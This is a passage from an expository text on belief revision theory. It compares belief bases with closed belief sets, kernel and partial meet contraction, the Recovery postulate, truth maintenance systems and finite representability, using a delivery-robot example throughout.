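| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(A÷p) | The new list does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | A÷p ⊆ A | The agent adds no sentences. |
| Relevance | If q ∈ A but q ∉ A÷p, then some A′ with A÷p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A has p ∉ Cn(A′) but p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q}) | The agent drops q only if q, added to the new list and perhaps some other dropped sentences, would make the difference to whether p follows. |
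| Uniformity | If p ∈ Cn(A′) exactly when q ∈ Cn(A′), for every A′ ⊆ A, then A÷p = A÷q | If the same parts of the list imply p and q, giving up either has the same result. |

Relevance requires the robot to keep c, since adding c to a part of its list never makes that part start to imply d. Uniformity is stricter than the AGM postulate of Extensionality, which covers only logically equivalent sentences. For example, d and b∧d are not equivalent, but a part of the robot's list must contain both b and b→d to imply either of them. The robot must therefore respond in the same way whether it has to give up d or b∧d. With a closed set, it could give up b∧d and still believe d. *Generalized Partial Meet and Kernel Contractions* (Garapa and Reis, 2024) studies more permissive operations on lists, which need only satisfy Extensionality.

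Kernel contraction starts from the other end and looks for the sentences that cause the trouble. A kernel for p is a smallest subset of A that implies p. (Ontology researchers call it a justification and use it to find errors.) An incision function σ picks sentences for removal. It may pick only sentences that occur in some kernel, and it must pick at least one from every non-empty kernel. Writing A⫫p for the set of kernels, we get:

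A÷p = A \ σ(A⫫p)

The robot's only kernel for d is {b, b→d}. It can remove b, b→d or both, so the same three results are possible as before.

The two methods can give different results when kernels overlap. Suppose the building has a second lift, and let f mean that this lift works. The robot's list is {b, e, f}, and the robot has to give up b∧(e∨f), the claim that its battery is charged and at least one lift works. The kernels are {b, e} and {b, f}. An incision function may cut b and f, which leaves {e}. The remainders are {b} and {e, f}, so partial meet contraction can produce only {b}, {e, f} or the empty list.

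The robot didn't need to cut f, because cutting b had already broken both kernels. Relevance forbids such a loss. Kernel contraction satisfies a weaker postulate, Core-retainment, which lets the agent drop q if *some* subset of A does not imply p but would with q added. Relevance also requires that subset to contain everything the agent has kept. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017) point out in *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* that this is the only difference between the two postulates. Every partial meet contraction of a list is thus a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions.

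A kernel contraction can also drop a sentence that the rest of the list still implies, unless the contraction is smooth. According to Garapa and Reis, the smooth kernel contractions on belief sets are exactly the operations that satisfy the six basic AGM postulates, so the choice between remainders and kernels matters mainly for lists.

### Should a lost belief come back?

The four postulates for lists do not include Recovery, the AGM requirement that adding p back after giving it up restores every old belief. Suppose the robot gives up d by dropping b, and the dispatcher then confirms that it can deliver today. Its list becomes {b→d, c, d}. This list does not imply b, because the robot cannot use b→d to infer from being able to deliver that its battery is charged. It does not regain its belief about the battery unless it takes another reading.

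In the AGM model, the robot would have kept d→b, "if I can deliver, my battery is charged". This sentence belongs to K because b does, and it is true in every world where d is false, so no contraction by d removes it. When the robot adds d back, it can therefore derive b again. That is arguably the better outcome here, since the robot doubted its battery only because of the review, which is now over.

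In *Criticism of the Model*, Fermé and Hansson (2018) give another case that supports Recovery. A man feels in the pocket where he usually keeps his latchkey, doesn't find it, and stops believing that he has it with him. Half a second later he finds it and has all his original beliefs again.

Other examples count against Recovery. Somebody reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a historical novel, and so gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. It seems reasonable to accept this without again believing in the son and the daughter, but Recovery restores both beliefs. In the AGM model the reader has kept the belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". If the beliefs are stored in a base that lists the son and the daughter separately, the reader drops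 both sentences, and the later report restores neither.

Recovery causes trouble even when the sentence learned later differs from the one given up. Suppose I believe that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. I then learn something that makes me give up the belief that he is a criminal, so I must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. If I now hear that George is a shoplifter, it follows that he is a criminal, and Recovery makes me believe again that he is a mass murderer.

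Reinhard Niederée found an even odder consequence, adapted here to the robot. The robot believes that its battery is charged (b) and has no opinion on whether the lift works (e). It gives up b∨e, and later learns e. Since e implies b∨e, Recovery restores the robot's old beliefs, including b, so learning that the lift works leads the robot to believe that its battery is charged.

Defenders of Recovery have explained these cases in two main ways. David Makinson argued that the counterexamples depend on the idea that one thing is believed only because of another. A belief set contains no such information, and he considered Recovery acceptable for these "naked" theories. Hansson replied that human beliefs always come with a structure of reasons, which guides our intuitions about every example. The lack of counterexamples among naked theories is therefore unsurprising, since nobody finds confirming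 examples there either.

Glaister (2000) argues in *Recovery Recovered* that the examples instead misdescribe what the person gives up. The reader of the novel gives up several sentences at once, including "Cleopatra had a son or had no daughter". That sentence is equivalent to "if she had a child, she had a son", which would have restored the belief that she had a son. A review of *Recovery Recovered* suggests that the two defences may have something in common, since in context, talk of discarding a belief can imply discarding whatever depends on it. If so, Glaister's reader also needs a record of what depends on what, which the belief set doesn't provide.

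Under the Core-retainment postulate, an agent may drop a belief only if that belief played some part in implying p. This seems to prevent needless losses without restoring too much, but Hansson (1991) proved in *Belief contraction without recovery* that on belief sets, Core-retainment and four of the other basic postulates together imply Recovery.

The sentence d→b shows why. It is true wherever d is false, so adding it to a set of sentences that does not imply d rules out none of the worlds where d is false, and the enlarged set doesn't imply d either. Since d→b never contributes to implying d, the robot must keep it under Core-retainment. The robot must likewise keep d→q for every q in K, and when it adds d back, these conditionals give it every q it used to believe. The argument doesn't apply to lists in general, because a list contains such conditionals only if somebody has put them there.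 Given the other basic postulates, Relevance is also equivalent to Recovery on belief sets, but it does not force Recovery on lists.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this theorem. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* takes it as a reason to trust Recovery again, since it is hard to find another way to formalize the idea that uninvolved beliefs should stay. Hansson concluded that belief sets don't seem to allow reasonable contraction without Recovery and turned to belief bases.

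Attempts to avoid Recovery while keeping closed sets have so far supported his view. The most plausible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is severe withdrawal, in which an agent that gives up p keeps only beliefs more entrenched than p. But then, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other too. A scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* must lose the belief about Shakespeare if she gives up the one about her car, or lose the belief about her car if she gives up the one about Shakespeare.

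Hansson's conclusion also fits the examples better. Uninvolved beliefs should stay, but the reader of the novel never held "if she had a child, she had a son" as a separate belief. It came from the book, and a theory that counts it as uninvolved leaves out its source. *Recovery and epistemic residue* accepts Recovery for closed sets as a useful over-simplification, which seems about right. That may still concede too much, since *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition* (2003) argues that Recovery fails for bare belief sets as well.

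### What a list can do with a contradiction

When the robot hears ¬d and simply adds it to its list, the list becomes {b, b→d, c, ¬d}. The list now implies every sentence, but it still has only four members, and c is still not involved in the conflict. Closing the list would destroy this information, because the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language. In an example from Oveisi and colleagues, the bases {p, ¬p, q} and {p, ¬p, ¬q} have the same closure, but giving up p turns the first into {¬p, q} and the second into {¬p, ¬q}.

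An agent with a list can therefore repair a contradiction after it has arisen. Hansson calls this consolidation. It means contracting by ⊥, which stands for any contradiction:

A! = A÷⊥

The robot's inconsistent list has a single kernel for ⊥, {b, b→d, ¬d}. The robot must drop at least one of these three sentences, and it keeps c.

The message itself is among the candidates for removal, which gives a robot with an unreliable dispatcher another way to reject what it hears. In semi-revision, the agent first adds the new sentence and then consolidates:

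A?p = (A ∪ {p})!

Credibility-limited revision needs a set of credible sentences fixed in advance. Semi-revision instead compares the message with the particular beliefs it conflicts with, so the robot might reject ¬d when it conflicts with a well-tested rule and a fresh battery reading, but accept it when the reading is a week old. The same method does not work for belief sets, because there is only one inconsistent belief set. Two agents with quite different beliefs, each told something that contradicts them, would both reach that set and have identical beliefs after restoring consistency.

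Lists also allow two kinds of revision that always accept the new sentence:

- Internal revision: A\*p = (A÷¬p) ∪ {p}
- External revision: A\*p = (A ∪ {p}) ÷ ¬p

Internal revision follows the Levi identity and passes through a state in which the agent has no opinion about p. External revision passes through a state in which the agent believes both p and ¬p, so it works only for lists.

With partial meet contraction, internal and external revision can produce the same results for a single message, but they differ in how they treat related messages. As we saw, the basic AGM postulates allow a robot to infer a flat battery from ¬d and a faulty rule from ¬d∧e. Internal revision of the robot's list rules this out without any supplementary postulate. The parts of the list that conflict with ¬d are the same as those that conflict with ¬d∧e, so by Uniformity the robot must drop the same sentences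 for both. External revision doesn't guarantee this because it works on a different list for each message. But its result never depends on whether the robot had already written the message down, while the result of internal revision can.

Wassermann gives a practical reason for adding first and removing afterwards. Some languages used in AI cannot express the negation of every sentence, so an agent cannot always contract by ¬p before adding p. It can still add p and then remove the contradiction.

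### Should equivalent lists change alike?

Many researchers saw the difference between Abe and Bob as a fault. In 1988 Dalal formulated the principle of irrelevance of syntax. It requires that a revision give the same result if we swap the base for another with the same closure, or the new sentence for an equivalent one. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued similarly. *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision* (Nebel 1992) quotes Marianne Winslett's complaint about a "morbid sensitivity to the syntax of the description of the world". The principle fits Newell's knowledge level, which has no data structures.

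An example shows why they were worried. Suppose the engineer enters the battery reading and the parcel's location on one line, so that the list is {b∧c, b→d}. Its remainders for d are {b∧c} and {b→d}. If the robot trusts its rule and keeps {b→d}, it loses the parcel's location only because the engineer typed the two facts together. Hansson's side has to hold that {b, c} and {b∧c} are different states of belief, and *Belief Bases* does say so of {p, q} and {p∧q}. The distinction is reasonable if the engineer meant the conjunction as a single report, to be trusted or rejected whole. If the engineer was only saving space, the robot has no reason to give up the parcel's location.

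Dalal, Winslett, and Katsuno and Mendelzon therefore wanted to revise worlds instead of sentences. Dalal's method measures the distance between two worlds by counting the basic sentences on which they differ, and moves to the nearest worlds in which the message is true. When the robot learns ¬d, the nearest worlds are those in which only d has changed, so the robot concludes that its battery is charged and its rule is wrong, whichever list its engineer wrote.

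Dalal's method gives the same result whatever the form of the list, but the result still depends on which sentences the engineer takes as basic. Suppose the engineer takes r, "the robot can deliver exactly when its battery is charged", as basic, and defines d from b and r. The robot believes b, c and r, which amounts to the same beliefs as before. Now ¬d is true when exactly one of b and r is true, so the robot can reach it by changing either. Both changes have distance 1, so the robot suspends judgement about the battery.

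Any revision needs some preference from outside logic. Nebel (1992) argues that for a legal code or an almost correct scientific theory, the sentences somebody chose to write down are a good source of that preference. What matters is the judgement that this particular set is worth more than another with the same consequences, not the syntactic form of the sentences.

His method also lets an engineer sort the list into groups by importance. The agent keeps as much of the most important group as it can without implying the unwanted sentence, then as much of the next group, and so on. In his example, a suspect says he went swimming at the beach. You saw that the sun was shining, and you firmly believe that anyone who goes swimming at the beach in sunshine gets a tan. Then you notice the suspect has no tan. If you rank the general rule first, your observation of the sunshine second and the suspect's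 statement last, you drop the statement and conclude that he lied.

Methods that look only at worlds can also overlook rules. *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (Binnewies, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this for logic programs, which are sets of facts and rules that a computer can run. A driver believes that San Francisco won't be foggy tonight, and that if there is heavy fog, the city will cancel the New Year fireworks. Fog is then forecast. The driver should now expect a cancellation, but the method leaves open whether the fireworks will be cancelled. This happens because "no fog" already makes the rule true, so the program has the same models with or without the rule.

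In another example, a driver takes one road because the other has roadworks. When the radio reports that the roadworks have finished, the method drops the belief that there are roadworks but keeps the conclusion that the first road is quicker.

These cases are awkward for the view that an agent's beliefs are fully described by the worlds they allow, but they don't show that every method based on worlds must fail. An engineer could rank foggy worlds without fireworks ahead of foggy worlds with them, and the robot or driver would then expect a cancellation. But the engineer would most likely get that ranking from the rule.

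### Can a selection function replace the list?

Defenders of belief sets can explain the case of Abe and Bob in the same way. They say the two men have the same belief set but different selection functions. Abe's gives priority to q over p↔q, and Bob's does the opposite. If this explanation always works, the list is convenient but the theory doesn't need it.

Nebel showed that a single revision of a finite list, with or without degrees of importance, gives the same beliefs as a partial meet revision of the list's closure K with a suitable selection function. The function selects every remainder of K that contains a preferred remainder of the list. If the robot prefers {b→d, c}, the function selects two of the eight remainders of K for d, both of which correspond to a flat battery and a parcel in room 3. After adding ¬d, the robot believes that its battery is flat and the parcel is still in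 room 3, as it would with the list.

A single ranking of worlds is not always enough, however, because the resulting revisions can violate Subexpansion. Nebel's agent keeps whatever all the preferred remainders imply, not only the sentences they share. Suppose the robot treats its three sentences as equally important and learns that it cannot deliver, and that b and c are not both true. Its remainders are {b} and {b→d, c}, so it believes that either its battery is charged and the parcel has moved, or its battery is flat and the parcel is in room 3. If it then learns that the parcel has moved, it concludes that its battery is charged. But if it learns all of this in one message, the remainders are {b} and {b→d}, and it has no opinion about the battery. No system of spheres behaves like this. Having no opinion looks more sensible here, which counts against treating everything on a list as equally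 important.

The reply fails for contraction. Given a base A for K, we can define a base-generated contraction of the belief set by K÷p = Cn(A÷p). It satisfies the first five AGM postulates but not, in general, Recovery. When Recovery fails, no selection function on K can reproduce the contraction, since every partial meet contraction of a belief set satisfies Recovery. When the robot drops b from its list, it loses d→b, which no choice among the remainders of K would have allowed.

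Three further postulates, added to those five, describe the contractions that come from applying partial meet contraction to a finite base:

- Finitude: every result is the closure of part of one fixed finite set.
- Symmetry: if two beliefs always stand or fall together, giving up either has the same result.
- Conservativity: the agent loses a belief only if it contributes in some way to implying the sentence given up.

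Rott (1993), in *Belief Contraction in the Context of the General Theory of Rational Choice*, restores Recovery and brings base-driven contraction back into the AGM model by adding a conditional to the result. In the robot's case, the conditional would be "if the robot can deliver, then everything on the old list is true." This doesn't affect revision, because once the robot learns ¬d, any sentence of the form "if d, then …" is true anyway. So the dispute over Recovery concerns only agents that stop believing something without starting to believe its negation, like the robot during the review.

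The AGM reply has a further weakness when a second message arrives. An AGM operation supplies no selection function for the new belief set, so Abe and Bob would each need to be given one. With bases, Abe's new list is {¬p, q} and Bob's is {¬p, p↔q}, so the lists still record the difference between them. Fermé and Hansson note that a small change to the AGM definition lets one selection function serve for every belief set, so the weakness can be fixed. Even with a list, the agent may have to decide how important the new sentence is.

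Someone also has to write the selection function. For the robot's closed set, it must specify a choice for each of the 16,383 different consequences that are not logical truths. With the list, an engineer only has to write three sentences and, where two of them compete, judge which to trust. In principle a selection function can hold the information needed for revision, but in practice an engineer would write the list first and compute the function from it.

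A list must be kept carefully to do this job. Suppose the robot derives d from b and b→d, and a programmer has it store d to save time. The list becomes {b, b→d, c, d}. The robot's belief set has not changed, but d is now a belief in its own right. If the robot then learns that its battery is flat, it drops b, keeps d, and sets off to make the delivery. To store d safely, the programmer would also have to record that it came from b and b→d.

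## How can a system keep track of why it believes something?

If a program stores a note of where each conclusion came from, it can withdraw a conclusion that has lost its support. This note is called a recorded reason, or a justification in papers on truth maintenance. Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stored such notes and ran alongside a problem solver, which held all the knowledge of the subject and drew all the inferences. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) illustrates this division of labour with a problem solver that derives Q(a) from P(a) and the rule that every P is a Q. The problem solver needs the structure of these sentences to draw the inference, but the truth maintenance system treats them as three meaningless symbols and records only that Q(a) came from the other two.

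### Labelling beliefs in or out

The system labels every sentence it tracks either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). "Out" does not mean false, just as the answer "no" to a query does not mean false.

In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) writes a recorded reason as (I, O, c), where I and O are lists of sentences and c is a sentence. If everything on I is in and everything on O is out, c must be in. If both lists are empty, c is a premise. If O is not empty, the system can use the reason to make an assumption, which it holds only as long as nothing on O is in.

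Suppose the building now has a spare robot, which the delivery robot can send in its place, and this counts as delivering. Let s mean that the spare robot is free, w that the battery reading is wrong, and k that somebody has booked the spare robot. The engineer enters c, b→d and s→d as premises, and the system also holds these reasons:

| Conclusion | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| b: the battery is charged | nothing | w |
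| s: the spare robot is free | nothing | k |
| d: the robot can deliver today | b, b→d | nothing |
| d: the robot can deliver today | s, s→d | nothing |

Since nothing supports w or k, they are out, and b, s and d are in. The system picks one valid reason as the current support for d, such as the one about the battery.

An engineer then reports that the battery reading is wrong, and the problem solver enters w as a premise. The only reason for b requires w to be out, so b goes out, and the battery no longer supports d. The system looks for another valid reason for d and finds the spare robot. Both s and s→d are in, and neither depends on d, so d stays in. Anything the robot has derived from d stays in too.

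Later the dispatcher books the spare robot. Now k is in, s goes out, and d goes out too because it has no valid reason left. The robot no longer believes that it can deliver, but it doesn't believe that it can't, because ¬d is also out.

The system keeps all four reasons even when they don't apply. If the dispatcher cancels the booking, k goes out, and s and d come back in without the problem solver making any new inferences.

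### Beliefs that support each other

Suppose there is no spare robot, and the engineer has added a reason from d to b, because only a charged robot could deliver. Then the battery reading turns out to be wrong. If b and d both stay in, each still gives a valid reason for the other, but nothing else supports either of them. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring a noncircular argument for every sentence that is in. The argument must start from reasons that don't require any sentence to be in, and it may use a sentence only after supporting it. Neither b nor d has such an argument, so both go out. A program can do this by labelling as out every sentence that might depend on the change, then bringing back in whatever it can support from the rest.

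Loops that run through out-lists cause different problems. If the robot assumes that a second parcel is in room 5 unless it believes the parcel is in room 6, and that it is in room 6 unless it believes it is in room 5, two labellings are acceptable. Doyle's system only approximates the labelling closest to the previous one, because the closest is hard to compute quickly. If the robot's only reason to believe p holds exactly when p is out, no labelling is acceptable. De Kleer notes that loops with an odd number of such reasons can keep the program running forever, and that detecting these loops takes a lot of computation.

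### Finding the assumption behind a contradiction

In the morning, when b and s were both in, the dispatcher could also have sent the message ¬d. The truth maintenance system treats d and ¬d as unrelated symbols, so the problem solver would have to record that together they yield a contradiction, ⊥. The system updates its labels to match its reasons but doesn't detect inconsistencies by itself. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance".

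When ⊥ goes in, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking traces the reasons for ⊥ backwards. It reaches the premise ¬d, and through d it reaches b and b→d. The only assumption among these is b, which the robot holds because w, the claim that the battery reading is wrong, is out. The procedure defeats b by recording a new reason for w, which brings w in if ¬d and b→d are in.

This is not enough, because the spare robot still supports d, so ⊥ is still in. A second round finds the assumption s and records a reason for k. Now d and ⊥ both go out. The robot has concluded that its battery reading is wrong and that somebody has booked the spare robot. The message and the two rules imply that the battery is flat and the spare robot isn't free, but not that anyone has booked it. The robot believes there is a booking because the engineer provided no other way for the assumption about the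 spare robot to fail.

If a contradiction depends on several assumptions, the procedure considers only those that do not rest on other assumptions and picks one, without any information about which is more reliable. It never removes a premise. If the engineer had entered b and s as premises, ⊥ would have stayed in. A truth maintenance system adds only conclusions that somebody has recorded a reason for, so the robot's beliefs about the parcel would be unaffected, whereas in classical logic it would then believe everything.

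An older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice even if that choice did not contribute to the conflict. De Kleer compares methods on a small puzzle with three unknowns, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1. A program must calculate a huge factorial from each unknown, and the result for y must differ from the results for x and z. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 factorials, and chronological backtracking takes 14. Eight of those 14 are unnecessary, because the program needs only one for each value of each unknown. A program that records its reasons avoids nearly all of this waste, because it can reuse earlier results and keep track of which combinations of choices failed.

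### Labelling beliefs with sets of assumptions

The puzzle has two solutions (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1), but Doyle's system can only represent one of them at a time. To compare them, a program has to switch back and forth, relabelling its beliefs each time. This was a serious limitation for de Kleer, who worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and predicts what the measurements should be. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, the program has to compare what would follow if different components had failed.

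De Kleer's system therefore labels each sentence with the sets of assumptions that support it. He calls a set of assumptions an environment. The label lists the smallest consistent environments from which the sentence follows by the recorded reasons. It omits any larger environment that also supports the sentence, because that environment contains one already listed.

Let B be the assumption that the battery is charged, S that the spare robot is free, and P that the parcel is in room 3. The label of d is then {B}, {S}. If the robot infers from c and d that the customer will get the parcel today, the label of that conclusion is {P, B}, {P, S}.

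To find out whether a sentence holds under a set of assumptions, the system checks whether the set includes an environment from the sentence's label. Under {P, B, S}, the robot can deliver. If the system gives up B, {P, S} still includes {S}, so d still holds. If it also gives up S, {P} includes neither {B} nor {S}, so d no longer holds. Doyle's system gives the same result, but here no label had to change.

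Circular support needs no special check either. If b and d support only each other, no assumption supports either of them, so both labels stay empty.

To label a new conclusion, the system combines the labels of the sentences it came from. In de Kleer's example, a program infers y = 0 from x + y = 1, whose label is {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and x = 1, whose label is {A, C}, {D, E}. It already has a record that A, B and E contradict each other. Taking one environment from each label in every possible way gives four unions:

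- {A, B, C}, which the program keeps.
- {A, B, C, D}, which it drops because {A, B, C} is enough.
- {A, B, D, E}, which it drops because it contains the contradictory set {A, B, E}.
- {B, C, D, E}, which it keeps.

De Kleer calls a contradictory set such as {A, B, E} a nogood. If the robot accepts the message ¬d on the assumption N that the dispatcher is reliable, {B, N} and {S, N} become nogoods. The system stops combining N with B or S, but d and ¬d both keep their labels. The robot can work out what to do if the dispatcher is right and what to do if not, without the system having to decide which assumption is false.

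This flexibility can take a lot of time and memory, because n assumptions give 2ⁿ environments and even a single label can become enormous. Suppose a delivery has 20 requirements, and the robot can meet each one in two ways. Each way depends on its own assumption. Forty-one recorded reasons describe this situation, two for each requirement and one that combines them. But the label of the conclusion has 2²⁰ environments, over a million, and none of them contains another.

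De Kleer thought such cases would be rare and the system would be practical even with 1,000 assumptions. Contradictions usually involve small sets of assumptions, and each small nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. He argued that the system would have to consider all 2ⁿ environments only if the problem had 2ⁿ solutions or took a comparable amount of work to set up. The delivery example fits his argument because it has exponentially many solutions, but an engineer could easily write it by accident. Later versions of the system compress labels to keep them from growing too large.

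### How this differs from contracting a list

Almeida and Casals see truth maintenance as a forerunner of belief bases and kernel contraction. An environment in a label is much like a kernel, since it is a minimal set of assumptions that yields a conclusion. A nogood is like a kernel for a contradiction. But a label depends only on recorded inferences, whereas a kernel depends on everything that follows logically.

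| | Belief base | Doyle's system | De Kleer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Sentences held in their own right | Sentences, reasons, and one in-or-out label for each sentence | Sentences, reasons, and sets of assumptions for each sentence |
| What happens to derived conclusions | The agent works them out again | The system relabels them | The system tests whether their assumptions still hold |
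| Who chooses what to give up | An engineer, through a selection or incision function | The backtracking procedure, among assumptions only | The problem solver, by choosing which assumptions to work with |

For the robot's list {b, b→d, s, s→d, c}, the kernels for d are {b, b→d} and {s, s→d}. Kernel contraction must remove something from each kernel, and it may remove the rules. Doyle's backtracking procedure can't remove the rules, because the engineer entered them as premises. If the engineer's rule is wrong, the procedure will retract the robot's belief about its battery instead.

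Doyle matches expansion with adding a premise, contraction with deleting every reason for a sentence, and revision with backtracking. If we treat the sentences labeled "in" as the robot's beliefs, we can check this kind of contraction against the six basic AGM postulates.

| Postulate | When the system deletes every reason for p |
|---|---|
| Closure | Fails. The sentences b and b→d can be in while d is out, if nobody has recorded the inference. |
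| Success | Holds for the label, since p goes out, but the remaining beliefs may still imply p. |
| Inclusion | Holds if no reason has an out-list. Otherwise giving up w, for example, can bring b in. |
| Vacuity | Holds. If p was already out, no label has to change. |
| Extensionality | Fails. The system treats b∧c and c∧b as different sentences, and either can be in without the other. |
| Recovery | Holds if no reason has an out-list, because everything derived from p comes back with it. |

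The weakness in Success is the most serious. Even if the system deletes both reasons for d, the robot still believes b and b→d, so the problem solver could derive d again at any moment. To give up d properly, somebody has to find and withdraw the beliefs that support it.

Recovery then fails, as it does for lists. Makinson's defence of Recovery doesn't help here, because it covers only beliefs stored without their reasons.

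### Should an agent keep its reasons at all?

According to the foundations theory, an agent should hold a derived belief only while it has a noncircular argument for that belief from basic beliefs. According to the coherence theory, the belief only has to fit with the agent's other beliefs, however the agent came by it. Writers usually treat Doyle's system as an example of the foundations theory and the AGM model as an example of the coherence theory.

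The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). In experiments, people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs, and they often go on believing something after the original evidence for it has been completely discredited. Harman thought it was reasonable to forget these reasons, because memory and attention are limited and people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivial matters, including the reasons for most beliefs they already hold. He held that people are justified in continuing to accept something unless they have a special reason not to. For example, few people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia remember how they found out, but it would be strange to tell them to stop believing it.

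In *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990, Gärdenfors called keeping track of the sources of beliefs "intellectually extremely costly", in a passage that Doyle quotes. He thought the benefits were small because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He also argued that an entrenchment ordering already contains information about reasons. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the agent stops believing that it is raining, the ordering determines whether it also gives up the belief about the hat. Gärdenfors used a definition from Wolfgang Spohn, under which the belief about the rain is a reason for the belief about the hat if the agent loses the second whenever it gives up the first.

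Doyle replied that a useful machine need not reason as people do, and that an agent can record reasons without consulting them every time something changes. He also showed how to build Harman's conservatism into a truth maintenance system. For each belief p, the system records a reason to hold p that applies unless the system believes somebody has directly challenged p, so p survives the loss of its original evidence.

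Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had offered no comparison of computing time. When no reason has an out-list, relabelling takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With out-lists it can take exponential time, but so can revision by a fixed entrenchment ordering. If the ordering is also supposed to contain the agent's reasons, it has to change whenever the agent finds a new one, and Doyle argued that this should take about as much computation as updating the reasons themselves. He had no precise analysis of how much computation that would take, so his argument undermines Gärdenfors's claim but doesn't prove the opposite.

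The robot with two ways to deliver is a counterexample to Spohn's definition. If the robot gives up b, it still believes d because of s, and if it gives up s instead, it still believes d because of b. Under the definition, then, neither b nor s is a reason for d, even though both are good reasons. Doyle makes the same objection using two independent beliefs, each of which implies that at least one of them is true, and doubts that anyone can find a better definition in terms of entrenchment.

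How useful it is to keep track of reasons also depends on the agent. Gärdenfors may be right that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, but a robot's battery reading can go out of date within hours. Harman's worry about clutter applies less to a machine with plenty of storage, although a label with a million environments is still clutter.

Having closed belief sets doesn't make the AGM model a good account of coherence. In a closed set every belief follows from others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that coherence theorists have a different kind of support in mind. For example, somebody who believes that Paris is the capital of France also believes that either Paris or Rome is. The second belief follows from the first but gives it no support. Choosing between a belief set and a belief base therefore doesn't settle whether an agent's beliefs support one another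 in the way a coherence theorist wants.

Doyle left open whether either theory contains the other mathematically, and *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* shows that the two are mathematically equivalent. Designers can therefore choose between them by convenience, and on that basis Doyle makes a strong case for storing reasons. A program that has just made an inference already has the reason for it and can store that reason in one step. To maintain an entrenchment ordering, it would have to weigh how recent each belief is, how specific it is and how much authority its source has. These considerations often conflict. Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining them is equivalent to combining voters' preferences, and Arrow's theorem proves that no method of doing so can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

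## Can a finite knowledge base always be changed into another finite one?

A program has finite memory, whether it stores sentences alone or sentences with their reasons. When it gives up a belief, it must be able to store the result. The AGM postulates don't guarantee this. They require the result to be a belief set, and some belief sets have no finite description.

### When there are finitely many worlds

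This problem does not arise for the delivery robot. Each subset of its sixteen worlds corresponds to one belief set, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 belief sets, including the inconsistent one. The robot can write any of them as a single sentence by describing each world that the belief set allows and joining the descriptions with "or".

For example, suppose the robot gives up d, "the robot can deliver today", under the engineer's ranking, which treats a flat battery as the likeliest explanation. It is left with four worlds:

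(b∧c∧d∧e) ∨ (b∧c∧d∧¬e) ∨ (¬b∧c∧¬d∧e) ∨ (¬b∧c∧¬d∧¬e)

A shorter equivalent is c∧(b↔d), which means that the parcel is in room 3 and the robot can deliver if and only if its battery is charged. Everything the robot now believes follows from this sentence.

A language with n basic sentences has 2ⁿ worlds and 2 to the power 2ⁿ belief sets. Any operation on these belief sets turns one finite description into another, though the descriptions may be far too long to use. A programmer could in principle store all the results in a table. Some recent research still assumes this finite case. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025), for example, uses a language with 2ⁿ worlds. Gärdenfors and Makinson wrote in 1988 that belief sets would be finite in all applications, if equivalent sentences are counted as the same.

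### More belief sets than descriptions

Many useful languages have infinitely many non-equivalent sentences. For example, a robot may need to represent facts about every future day or any number of lockers. Let q₁ mean that locker 1 holds a parcel, q₂ that locker 2 does, and so on without end.

A finite description is a finite string of symbols from some fixed alphabet. We can list all such strings, starting with those of one symbol, then those of two, and so on. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members can be listed like this.

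No list can contain every belief set of the locker language. Suppose we have a list of belief sets, and we select locker n exactly when the nth belief set does not contain qₙ. Now suppose a robot believes only qₙ for each selected locker n, and whatever follows from those beliefs. Its belief set differs from the nth one on the list about locker n, for every n, so it is not on the list. The finite descriptions in any notation can be listed, so there are more belief sets than finite descriptions.

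A single contraction can leave a robot with a belief set that it cannot finitely describe, even if its beliefs started as a finite list and it received only finite messages.

Let p mean that the depot is open, and suppose the robot believes only p and its consequences, so that K = Cn({p}). When it has to give up p, it uses maxichoice contraction and admits a single additional world, w, in which the depot is closed and all the lockers are empty. It now believes whatever is true both in w and in every world where the depot is open. This includes p∨¬qᵢ for every locker i, which means that if the depot is closed, locker i is empty.

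No finite list of sentences has exactly these consequences. Suppose one did. It would mention only finitely many lockers, so we can pick a locker n that it doesn't mention. Let w′ be the world that differs from w only in that locker n holds a parcel. Every sentence on the list is true in w, and therefore also in w′, because none of them mentions locker n. But p∨¬qₙ is false in w′, since the depot is closed there and locker n is full. The list therefore does not imply p∨¬qₙ, which the robot believes.

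The robot's contraction satisfies all eight AGM postulates if w ranks first among the worlds outside K and the rest tie for second. Full meet contraction would have avoided the problem by admitting every world where the depot is closed. That leaves only the logical truths, which the empty list implies.

The robot's new beliefs still have a short description in English: either the depot is open, or it is closed and all the lockers are empty. A more expressive notation might therefore have given this result a finite description. But the robot could instead have admitted a world in which the full lockers follow no pattern. There are uncountably many worlds in which the depot is closed, and each leads to a different belief set, so most of the possible results have no finite description in any notation.

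### What should a finite agent require?

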